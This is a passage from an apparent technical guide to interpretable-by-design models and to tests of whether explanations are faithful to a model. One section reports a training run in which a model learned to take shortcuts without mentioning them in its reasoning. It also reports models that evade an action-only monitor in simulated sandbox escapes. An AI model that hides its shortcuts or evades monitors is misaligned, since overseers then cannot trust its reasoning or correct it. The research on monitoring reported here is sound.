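Suppose an engineer replaces the alarm with a network that outputs θ1·x1 + θ2·x2, computing new coefficients for every input and displaying them as its explanation. At (1, 1) the correct level is 1, so any two coefficients that add up to 1 give the correct output. The pair (1, 0) gives all the credit to the first sign, (1/3, 2/3) agrees with Integrated Gradients, and (5, −4) presents the second sign as evidence against the alarm. All of them have zero prediction loss. More training examples would not single out one pair, because the coefficients can change from one input to the next.

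A correct output doesn't determine the explanation, so the designer has to add a constraint that does. Some designs compare the explanation with human examples. Others limit what the network can use to make its prediction, or require the coefficients to behave like slopes.

### Written justifications

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) used explanations written by people as examples. It started from SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. More than 6,000 online workers highlighted the words they considered essential to each label and then explained the label in a sentence. For a pair in which an adult holds a stick in the first sentence and walks away empty-handed in the second, the worker wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

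The researchers' first network turns a pair into one list of numbers. A classifier predicts the label from this list, and a decoder then writes a sentence from the same list, starting with the predicted label. The training objective was

L = α·L_label + (1 − α)·L_explanation

with α = 0.6. Accuracy was 83.96%, compared with 84.01% for the same network without explanations. Camburu and colleagues then checked the first 100 test pairs by hand. The network had labelled 80 of them correctly, but only about 35% of the explanations for those 80 were right, even with partial credit. They had chosen the settings that gave the best labels, not the best sentences.

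Nothing in this design guarantees that the explanation reflects how the classifier chose its label. The classifier doesn't use the sentence, so deleting the decoder would leave every label unchanged. The decoder learns to write what a person would have written about that label, so a network that relies on a spurious signal could still learn to give a plausible reason for its answer.

Still, a correct explanation is harder to guess than a correct label. When the researchers showed a network only the second sentence of each pair, it chose the right label for 66 of 100 pairs, probably helped by words such as "sleeping", which appears mostly in contradictions. A network that also saw only the second sentence wrote correct explanations for about 7 of the 100.

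Reversing the order makes the explanation part of the calculation. One network writes an explanation from the pair, and another predicts the label from that explanation alone, so the link between explanation and label is faithful by construction. Accuracy fell to 81.71%, but about 64% of the checked explanations were correct. A person still has to judge whether the second network used the reasoning or merely the phrasing. Workers had tended to use stock phrases for each label, such as "Just because … doesn't mean …" for pairs that neither agree nor conflict. The researchers had the most formulaic 11% of explanations rewritten, but subtler habits may remain. A network that read only the human explanations recovered the label 96.83% of the time.

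Lay users can read such sentences without training, which Ras and colleagues count as an advantage. They also warn that generated explanations can be inconsistent and that suitable training data take a long time to collect.

### Extracted rationales

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, did without human explanations. Their network picks a few words from a text and bases its prediction on those words alone:

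1. A generator reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of selection.
2. The program draws a selection z from these probabilities, where z_t is 1 if it keeps word t and 0 if it drops it.
3. An encoder predicts the output from the selected words.

Training minimises the average of

cost = (prediction − label)² + λ1·Σ_t z_t + λ2·Σ_t |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The λ1 term penalises every selected word, and the λ2 term penalises every switch between keeping and dropping words, which favours phrases over scattered words. Because each word is either kept or dropped, the selection is not differentiable, so the program samples several selections and makes those with lower loss more probable. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes training the two parts together from labels alone as difficult. An encoder that has only seen useless selections is poor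 at distinguishing better selections from worse ones.

Lei and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). For about 1,000 reviews, people had marked which aspect each sentence described. The generator selected only 7% to 14% of the text. Of the words it selected for appearance, 96% came from sentences about appearance. The figures were 95% for smell and 80% for palate. When the researchers picked the same share of words by attention weight in a comparison network, the figures were 81%, 88% and 65%. According to *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), the method predicts about as well as a network that uses the full text, while mostly using no more than 30% of it. On a forum for computer questions, selecting about 12% of the words found similar questions slightly better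 than using the whole body of the question.

The beer results depend on how Lei and colleagues prepared the data. A beer with a high rating for one aspect usually has high ratings for the others, so words about taste also predict the rating for appearance. They therefore trained on reviews in which the ratings diverged. If trained on the full collection, the generator might well have selected words about taste as the rationale for an appearance rating. That rationale would have scored badly in this test, even though it accurately showed what the encoder used.

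A rationale is faithful by construction only in what it excludes, because the encoder never receives the dropped words. But the generator has read them all, and its choice of which words to keep can carry information. It could in principle keep a comma from every favourable review and a full stop from every unfavourable one, and the encoder could learn to tell the reviews apart by the punctuation mark. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, raise a broader limit, that a rationale shows what text the network uses but not how it uses it, which the reader is left to infer.

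For the alarm at (1, 1), a rationale network penalised for each sign it keeps would keep one sign and drop the other. Either sign alone gives the right level with the same penalty, so the choice between them is arbitrary. As with an anchor, the user would not learn that the other sign was also enough.

### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's own design, the self-explaining neural network or SENN, has the same form as the engineer's replacement alarm, except that it can use concepts in place of raw features:

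f(x) = θ1(x)·h1(x) + … + θk(x)·hk(x)

One part of the network, the concept encoder, turns the input into a few values h, each of which measures how strongly a concept is present. Another part computes a coefficient θ for each concept. The network multiplies each value by its coefficient and adds the results, and the explanation is the list of concepts with their coefficients. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints, such a network is no easier to interpret than any other deep network.

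Their constraint is a penalty on coefficients that differ from the slopes of the output:

L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − Σ_i θ_i(x)·∇h_i(x)‖

If the penalty is zero, the coefficients correctly predict how the output responds to small changes in the concepts. The full objective is L_prediction + λ·L_θ + ξ·L_h, where L_h measures how well a decoder can rebuild the input from the concepts. This term keeps the concepts from discarding too much of the input.

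For the alarm, the penalty leads to a single answer, though not a very satisfying one. At (1, 1) both slopes are 0 but the coefficients have to add up to 1, so the penalty can't reach zero. It is smallest, at about 0.71, when both coefficients are 1/2, which doesn't reflect the double weight of the second sign. If the engineer also allows a constant, the network can set it to 1 and both coefficients to 0. The output is then right and the penalty is zero, but the explanation is (0, 0), the same as the plain gradient.

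The sum is faithful by construction, because the contributions add up exactly to the output. Setting a coefficient to zero removes a concept without a grey patch or a replacement word. The network learns its concepts without names, so the researchers display the training examples with the highest values for each one and leave the viewer to work out what they have in common. In a network for handwritten digits, one concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, which occur mostly in 7s. In a network for small colour photographs, the explanation for a deer misclassified as a ship suggested that the blue background caused the error. The concept encoder is itself a convolutional network, and the explanation doesn't cover how it works.

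### Prototypes

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, give each concept a picture from the start. Their prototypical part network, ProtoPNet, classifies a photograph by comparing its parts with parts of training photographs. For 200 species of bird, it works as follows:

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors.
2. The program compares this grid with 2,000 prototypes, ten per species, each of which is a vector of the same length. It finds the squared distance d² from each prototype to the nearest vector in the grid and converts it into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a very small constant.
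3. A final layer multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to give a score for each species.

A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.02 gives about 3.9. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head had a similarity of 6.5 to a prototype head of that species, and the wing had a similarity of 4.4 to a prototype wing.

Training adds two terms to the prediction loss. One pulls some part of every photograph towards a prototype of its own species, and the other pushes all its parts away from the prototypes of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the closest vector from a training photograph of the same species, so that a user can see the patch it came from. The last step shrinks the weights that count resemblance to one species as evidence against another.

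The network calculates its prediction from the similarities and weights, so this part of the explanation is faithful by construction. But a user who sees two bird heads side by side and assumes that the network compared their beaks is adding an interpretation. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) notes that the similarity is a distance between internal vectors, which might reflect colour, texture or something that no person would notice. The paper therefore adds to each prototype an estimate of how much characteristics such as hue and shape matter to it.

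In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) found cases where the network's measure of similarity differs from human judgement. JPEG compression, which hardly changes how a photograph looks, could alter the similarity scores enough to make the network's decisions incomprehensible. The displayed patch can also be smaller than the area its vector represents, because deep convolutional layers combine information from a wide area. A vector whose patch shows only the head may also contain information from the branch behind it. Chen and colleagues found that prototypes resembling patches from several species usually showed background, and their program can remove these prototypes automatically.

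### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model gives its concepts names as well. The Field Guide doesn't describe this design, although Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, presented it before the guide's final version appeared. One part of the network, g, predicts a list of concepts that people have labelled in the training data. Another part, f, predicts the final output from those concepts and nothing else:

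prediction = f(g(x))

For knee X-rays, the model predicts the severity of arthritis from ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. For birds, it predicts which of 200 species is shown from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training. An independent bottleneck trains f on the true concept labels. A sequential bottleneck trains g first, then trains f on g's predictions. A joint bottleneck trains both at once by minimising L_prediction + λ·L_concepts.

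Users can also edit the concept values. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can correct that value and the network will recompute the grade. When the researchers simulated such corrections, accuracy improved substantially. They stress that an edit shows how the model's prediction depends on a concept, not what would happen to a patient if their knee changed.

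On the X-rays, the joint bottleneck had a typical error of 0.418 grades, slightly better than the standard network's 0.441. Doctors use the same ten features to assign the grade, so the bottleneck loses little information. On the birds, the joint bottleneck misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for the standard network and about 24% for the other two bottlenecks.

The step from concepts to output is faithful by construction. A person still has to check whether a unit labelled "black wings" detects black wings, because accuracy on the concept labels can't show this. The joint bottleneck got only 3% of the bird attributes wrong, but Koh and colleagues had cleaned up the labels by majority vote, giving every bird of a species the same attributes. A network could therefore recognise a crow by its beak and report black wings that are out of view. Similarly, if the alarm's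 two signs always occur together in the records, a unit for "first sign present" could respond only to the second sign and still be right every time.

### Concepts that carry extra information

A concept unit outputs a number, which can carry more information than whether the concept is present. The difference between 0.81 and 0.84 on the "bone spur" unit means nothing to a doctor, but the next layer could use it as information about the grade that has nothing to do with bone spurs. Researchers call this leakage. Joint training encourages it, because any extra information that improves the prediction lowers the total loss.

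*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares two designs. A standard bottleneck learns to predict each concept from its unit, which ensures that the unit contains the concept but lets it contain other information too. A minimal bottleneck also learns to predict the unit's value from the concept. Extra information makes that value harder to predict, so training discourages it. A simpler defence against leakage is to train f on the true yes-or-no concept labels, so that it never learns to use the extra information. On the birds, this independent bottleneck had an error rate about four percentage points higher than the joint one, and leakage may account for part of that gap.

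Labelling every training image with 112 attributes takes a lot of work. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) explains that recent bottlenecks avoid this labelling by using models trained on captioned pictures, such as CLIP. CLIP can score how well a phrase matches a photograph, so the designer only has to supply a list of phrases.

The phrases may not matter, however. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave such bottlenecks irrelevant concepts and tested them on ImageNet100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy was above 85% whether the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

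This happens when both steps are linear, because together they form a single linear step. Suppose the concept layer computes a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2, labelled "jurisprudence" and "record". The final layer can recover the alarm's sum, x1 + 2·x2, as 1.5·a − 0.5·b, whatever the labels are. A user who reads the weights 1.5 and −0.5 as the importance of two legal concepts learns nothing about the alarm.

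Tapli and colleagues insert a nonlinear step before the concepts and report that accuracy then depends on whether the concepts suit the images. They also recommend testing every bottleneck with an irrelevant set of concepts. The test is easy to run, and if accuracy barely changes, the named concepts don't explain the predictions.

### The cost in accuracy

Image transformers can also be designed to explain themselves. An ordinary vision transformer cuts an image into patches and mixes information between them in every layer. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) introduces the Hindered Transformer, which removes most of that mixing. Its patches only add contributions to one shared vector, which the network uses to predict the class. Each class score is therefore an exact sum of the patches' contributions, which can be shown as a heatmap without a separate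 explanation method. As in a self-explaining network, the contributions depend on the whole input, so removing one patch changes the contributions of the others.

| Design | Task | Accuracy of a comparable network | Accuracy of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence written after the label | Sentence pairs | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Sentence written before the label | Sentence pairs | 84.0% | 81.7% |
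| SENN with the strongest penalty tested | Digits | 99.1% (no penalty) | 98.7% |
| ProtoPNet built on VGG-19 | Cropped bird photographs | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ProtoPNet built on ResNet-152 | Cropped bird photographs | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| Joint concept bottleneck | Bird photographs | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Hindered Transformer | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 81.1% to 83.6% | 75.0% |

The sentence written after the label doesn't reduce accuracy because it doesn't restrict the prediction. The Hindered Transformer loses the most accuracy because it removes part of what makes transformers accurate. Averaging neighbouring patches between layers raised its accuracy from 71.5% to 75.0% but made the explanations less precise.

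ProtoPNet's accuracy depends on the underlying network, and with VGG-19 the prototypes improved it. Chen and colleagues also raised accuracy to 84.8% by adding the scores of three ProtoPNets. The combined network has the same form, but it has thirty prototypes per species, which is a lot for a user to look through.

### The reasoning text of language models

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This resembles the version of e-SNLI that explains first and then predicts, but it lacks both of that design's constraints. Camburu and colleagues trained their network to write explanations that match human ones, whereas developers train reasoning text largely by rewarding the final answer, so the text only has to be useful to the model. The second network in e-SNLI received only the explanation, but a language model can also use the original question and its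 own internal values, so its answer need not depend on the text. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore class such reasoning as a post hoc technique rather than as interpretable by design.

An explanation loss can make a model's explanations worse if it rewards the wrong thing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the reasoning became a less faithful record of what the model did. A developer who counted only the open mentions would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites this run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

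Reasoning text may also become less informative without any such accident. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Even so, the institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. In its tests, when researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

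### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and one of ProtoPNet's designers, argues against explaining black boxes when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she reasons that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that is right for nine cases in ten is wrong for the tenth, and the user doesn't know which case that is. She also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially for tables with meaningful columns.

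The additive models from the section on surrogates support her view on credit data but not on bike rentals, where they did much worse than the network. For photographs, even ProtoPNet is only partly interpretable, because its readable last steps depend on an ordinary convolutional network with millions of weights.

The usual reply is that for many tasks nobody knows how to build a readable model. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, accept this but still prefer interpretable models where they are feasible. By "interpretable" they mean that the decision logic is explicit by design and simple enough for a person to follow. They add that no one knows how to build a large language model like this, so post hoc methods are often the only tools available.

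Some researchers have made language models easier to read without meeting that standard. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models in which most weights are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. They could then trace how a model handled simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string in computer code. Setting more weights to zero made the models easier to read but less capable. Making the models larger improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and even a small language model such as LLaMA-3.2-1B has more than a billion.

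## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

Researchers usually don't know the true explanation, so they change something that should alter a faithful one, such as the weights, the input or the training data, and check whether the explanation changes. Some of these tests take minutes on a trained network, while others require training new networks.

### Randomise the weights or the labels

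A heatmap that reflects what a network learned should change when that learning is erased. Julius Adebayo and colleagues based a test on this idea in 2018. The user computes a heatmap, replaces the trained weights with random numbers, usually starting at the output layer and working backwards, and computes the heatmap again. In a second version, the user trains another network on shuffled labels and compares its heatmaps with the original ones. If the heatmaps hardly change, they probably depend more on the image than on what the network learned. *FedXCrop* (Saini and Manikandan, 2026) reports that some methods failed in 2018, producing nearly identical maps for trained and random networks.

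Saini and Manikandan ran the test on a network that recognises crop diseases by sorting photographs of leaves into 38 classes, with an accuracy of 99.4%. They compared Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image (here 20). For 40 photographs of apple leaves, they measured the rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after randomisation. A value of 1 means the pixels are in the same order in both heatmaps, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

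| Part of the network with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the four blocks before it | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

With a random classifier the network's answers are worthless, but SmoothGrad still ranked the pixels much as before. Saini and Manikandan conclude that much of its map depends on the structure of the image. This affects how to read another of their results. SmoothGrad's highest-scoring pixel fell on diseased tissue in 62% of the photographs, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM. But a diseased spot is also a patch of strong contrast, which a method driven by the image would mark anyway. (The researchers had no expert outlines of the disease and identified it by colour.)

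A method can fail the test without being at fault. When only the classifier is random, the earlier layers are still trained and respond to spots and edges. SmoothGrad's correlation fell sharply once four more blocks were random, so part of its map probably reflected what those earlier layers had learned. A second reason is that some methods multiply by the input. Gradient × input gives a black pixel a score of 0 in every network, so two maps of a white digit on a black background always match in the background. The alarm model shows a third reason. Its slopes at (1, 1) are both 0, and they stay 0 if we replace its weights of 1 and 2 with 3 and 4. The plain gradient therefore gives the same scores for both versions, and it is right about the slopes each time.

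Passing the test proves even less, because a method can pass without explaining anything about the network. For example, a program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass, since it would draw a different heatmap for every network.

### Explanations of random networks

Randomisation can also provide a standard for judging explanations that are not heatmaps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many small regions of the salmon's brain without correcting for their number, and found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. If each of 1,000 regions has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 50 will look active by chance.

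The paper collects similar cases from AI. Heatmaps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis have all produced convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The remedy it proposes is a hypothesis test:

1. Choose a statistic T that measures how well the explanation fits the network. For a heatmap, T could be the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of changing each feature.
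2. Compute T for the trained network.
3. Give the same architecture random weights, apply the same method and compute T again. Repeat this for B random networks.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of random networks whose T is at least as high) / (B + 1).

A small p means random networks rarely yield an explanation that fits this well. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100, it is about 0.01.

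One experiment applied this test to BERT, a language model. For each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict whether film-review sentences were positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But so did probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the trained model's results were not statistically distinguishable from theirs at any layer. When the researchers used probes to identify parts of speech instead, only the middle layers of the trained model gave better results than the random copies.

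BERT's layers may still contain information about sentiment. A word like "awful" is already in the input, random layers pass much of that information on, and a probe can learn to use it. Comparing the probe with guessing therefore doesn't separate what the text contains from what training added. In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from the representations of their names in a small model, Pythia-160M. The word vectors at the input accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had added some information here.

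*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes ruling out random networks as a weak test, because several incompatible explanations can all pass it. For the alarm at (1, 1), "the first sign set it off" and "the second sign set it off" both predict the correct level, so a p-value can't separate them. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits, or testing the network in ways that could distinguish between them, such as running the alarm with one sign at a time.

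### Delete or insert features in order of their scores

A deletion test checks the ranking of the features. It removes the highest-scoring features first, a few at a time, and records the model's output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output falls early and the area under the output curve is small. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the highest-scoring features first, so a good ranking gives a large area.

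Suppose the alarm's signs are at 0.2 and 0.3, which gives a level of 0.8. If a heatmap ranks the second sign first, removing the signs in that order gives levels of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, with an area of 0.30. The opposite ranking gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0, with an area of 0.50. A smaller area is better, so the correct ranking scores better. When both signs are at 1, however, both rankings give 1, 1 and 0. A poor deletion score can therefore mean that the ranking is wrong or that one feature makes up for the loss of another.

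The two tests can also rank methods differently. In the crop-disease study, SmoothGrad did better on deletion, with an area of 0.29 compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM did slightly better on insertion, with 0.78 compared with 0.76. Saini and Manikandan filled deleted pixels with the average colour and began the insertion test from a blurred photograph, so the network processed a different kind of unnatural image in each test.

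Zimmermann and Loho (2026) show in *Hidden Monotonicity* how much unnatural images can distort the scores. They included a heatmap of random numbers in their comparison, which used 566 photographs with outlines of the main object. In their version of the deletion test, called pixel flipping, a higher score means that the class score falls faster over the first 20% of pixels. They also used the pointing game, which counts how often the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object.

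| Heatmap for VGG-16 | Pixel flipping (higher is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.85 | 80% |
| Random numbers | 1.59 | 46% |
| Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 1.25 | 83% |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 72% |

The random heatmap beat Grad-CAM++ and occlusion on pixel flipping, although it came last in the pointing game. This is probably because random deletion scatters grey dots over the whole photograph and disrupts the network's input everywhere, while Grad-CAM++ deletes one compact region and leaves the rest intact. A high score can therefore reflect how disruptive the pattern of deleted pixels is. A better control would delete a region of the same size and shape elsewhere in the photograph.

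A method's settings can also change how well it scores on each test. Zimmermann and Loho applied their own method, SplitCAM, at an early and a late layer of another network, ResNet-18. The early layer scored 1.40 on pixel flipping and 75% on the pointing game, while the late layer scored 0.88 and 97%. Reporting only one of the tests could therefore make either layer look like the better choice.

### Remove and retrain

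In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed training a new network on images with pixels removed, so that the holes don't confuse it. They called the method ROAR, for Remove and Retrain. The user computes heatmaps for all the training and test images, replaces the highest-scoring pixels in each with a constant value, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The user then does the same with an equal number of randomly chosen pixels. If accuracy falls further than it does with random removal, the marked pixels carried information that the remaining ones could not replace.

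However, the result describes the retrained network rather than the original. Suppose the alarm's two signs always occur together in the records, and the original device responds only to the first. A faithful explanation attributes the alarm entirely to the first sign. When we remove that sign from the records and retrain, the new device learns to use the second sign and is just as accurate, so the faithful explanation fails the test.

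The test can also score an unfaithful explanation too high or a faithful one too low, because the shape of the deleted region carries information. If a method always deletes a bird-shaped region from photographs of birds, the new network can recognise the class by the outline of the hole, and accuracy hardly drops. The test also takes a lot of computation. Comparing three methods at five levels of removal requires fifteen training runs, before any repeats to allow for chance.

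ROAR is more useful for studying which pixels in a dataset carry information about the label. It gives weak evidence about why a particular network made a particular prediction.

### Rankings that change when the network is retrained

The same two signs cause trouble for anyone who ranks features by importance. One training run may produce a device wired to the first sign and the next a device wired to the second. Both are perfectly accurate, and a correct explanation ranks the signs in opposite orders. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no method can avoid this when features are correlated in such a way that equally good models rank them differently. They consider three properties that a user might want in a ranking:

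- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's own importance scores do.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained version of the model.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair of features. (This is unrelated to the completeness of scores.)

A complete ranking must put one of the two signs above the other. If the ranking is also stable, it must keep that order for both devices, which makes it unfaithful to one of them. Caraker and colleagues also checked this proof by computer.

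Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their example is a lender whose model uses annual income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. If income is listed as the main reason for refusals, the debt-to-income ratio might be listed instead after the lender retrains the model on the same data with a different random seed. They recommend averaging the SHAP importance scores of at least 25 retrained models and accepting ties. The resulting ranking is incomplete because it treats interchangeable features as equally important.

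Whether averaging scores across retrained models is an improvement depends on the claim being made. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so it suits a researcher who wants to know which measurements matter in the data. An auditor has to examine the specific model that refused the loans, and that model's scores may be faithful to it even if retraining would produce a model with different scores.

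### Plant a known signal

Some tests, such as the pointing game, compare a heatmap with an outline drawn by people. If the two don't match, the heatmap may be wrong, or it may accurately show that the network relies on the background. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared heatmaps with outlines of animals and of diseased lung tissue. They tested eleven networks, the largest with more than forty times as many weights as the smallest. Heatmaps from larger networks did not consistently match the outlines better, and some networks predicted well even though their heatmaps hardly overlapped the outlined regions. To find out whether such heatmaps are wrong, a researcher needs a network whose evidence is already known.

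Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built such networks by planting a spurious signal in the training data. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate the patient's stage of development), X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, which appeared only in images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They classed the network as spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the signal, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

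They first tested heatmaps on images that contained the tag. For a spurious network, the ideal heatmap marks only the tag. They scored each heatmap's similarity to that ideal, with 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They then repeated the test on a normal network, which ignored the tag.

| Method | Hands: network uses the tag | Hands: network ignores it | Dogs: network uses the tag | Dogs: network ignores it |
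|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they often seemed to highlight it when the network did not. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's heatmaps looked slightly more like a marked tag for the network that ignored the tag than for the one that used it. An engineer who saw only one of these heatmaps could easily conclude that a sound network was using the tag. For the blurred background, none of the methods was reliable, even on images that contained the blur.

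A spurious signal is harder to detect when an engineer does not suspect one and examines ordinary images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of spurious and normal networks on such images and concluded that the heatmaps would not alert her. Their similarity figures only weakly support this. For three of the four methods, the figures were between 0.32 and 0.42, which the researchers' own rule of thumb treats as mostly weak similarity, so the heatmaps did differ. The researchers also did not measure how much two normal networks differ from each other. A better argument is that the engineer has only one network, and a heatmap cannot mark a tag that is not in the picture.

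The other two kinds of explanation had the same limitation. TCAV revealed the network's reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them among the concepts to test, but not its reliance on the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, the results for spurious and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. Influence functions ranked more tagged training images near the top, but only if the user thought to ask about a tagged image. An experiment with 200 people gave similar results.

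To test for a planted or suspected signal, the user has to choose inputs that contain it and generate explanations for the class associated with it. Running the same test on a network known to ignore the signal shows how often the method falsely reports it. Passing the test does not show whether the method would reveal signals that nobody thought to plant.

### What a classifier can find in a heatmap

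In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations may contain the evidence even if people can't see it. They also objected to the similarity measures. In a made-up example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure of how well a method finds a known signal, compared with 1 for a perfect method.

Their own measure replaces the engineer with a classifier that predicts from a single explanation whether it came from a spurious network. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean networks to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and scored it by its accuracy on the other 60 networks, where guessing would be right half the time.

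On pictures of three-dimensional coloured shapes, the classifier correctly classified 99% to 100% of the Integrated Gradients heatmaps. It did almost as well on images that lacked the signal and belonged to unrelated classes, where a person would see nothing suspicious. On pictures of flat shapes, its accuracy was 72% to 83%. Across both sets of pictures, its accuracy was 68% to 89% with influential training examples and 57% to 74% with concept-based explanations.

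These results are consistent with the failures on X-rays and dogs. Cardozo and colleagues showed that relying on a planted signal leaves traces throughout a network's heatmaps. But they trained their classifier on 140 labelled networks, half of which relied on the same signal it then had to detect. An engineer who doesn't know what the signal is cannot assemble such a collection. It remains to be shown that a classifier trained on some signals can detect a different one, and do so in photographs rather than simple shapes.

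### Why complete and linear scores can mislead

All these tests examine particular networks, but a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) applies to a whole group of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It concerns what a score reveals about how the network behaves near an input, such as whether a small rise in an applicant's income would raise or lower the output.

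The methods it covers are complete and linear. Completeness has the same meaning as for Integrated Gradients, except that the baseline may be a whole set of inputs, whose average output then counts. Linear, in the sense the theorem needs, means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

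- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of values in question.
- The possible models include any that combine the behaviours in question near the input with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Networks of moderate size with ReLU units can do this.

Completeness can require the same score for devices that respond differently to a change in their input. Suppose three devices each have one warning sign, which is at 0.8, with a baseline of 0. In the first device, the level equals the strength of the sign. In the second, the level climbs to 0.8 by the time the sign reaches half strength and then stays there. In the third, it climbs to 1 at half strength and then falls, reaching 0.8 when the sign is at 0.8. All three levels are 0 at the baseline and 0.8 when the sign is at 0.8, so completeness requires a score of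 0.8 for each. Yet a slightly stronger sign would raise the first level, leave the second unchanged and lower the third.

The reverse also happens. We can change the first device only below half strength, so that its level is 0.8 when the sign is absent and falls to 0.5 at half strength. It behaves exactly as before at strengths near 0.8, but its score is now 0.

The proof extends this to any number of features by using a model that responds only to the feature in question. Linearity keeps the other features from affecting that feature's score, and completeness then forces the score to equal the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the function far from the input can give that average any value without altering its behaviour nearby, so any local behaviour is compatible with any score.

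Now suppose a user looks at the score and decides between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the user recognises it, and let sensitivity be the same for the second. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the score and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. So no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

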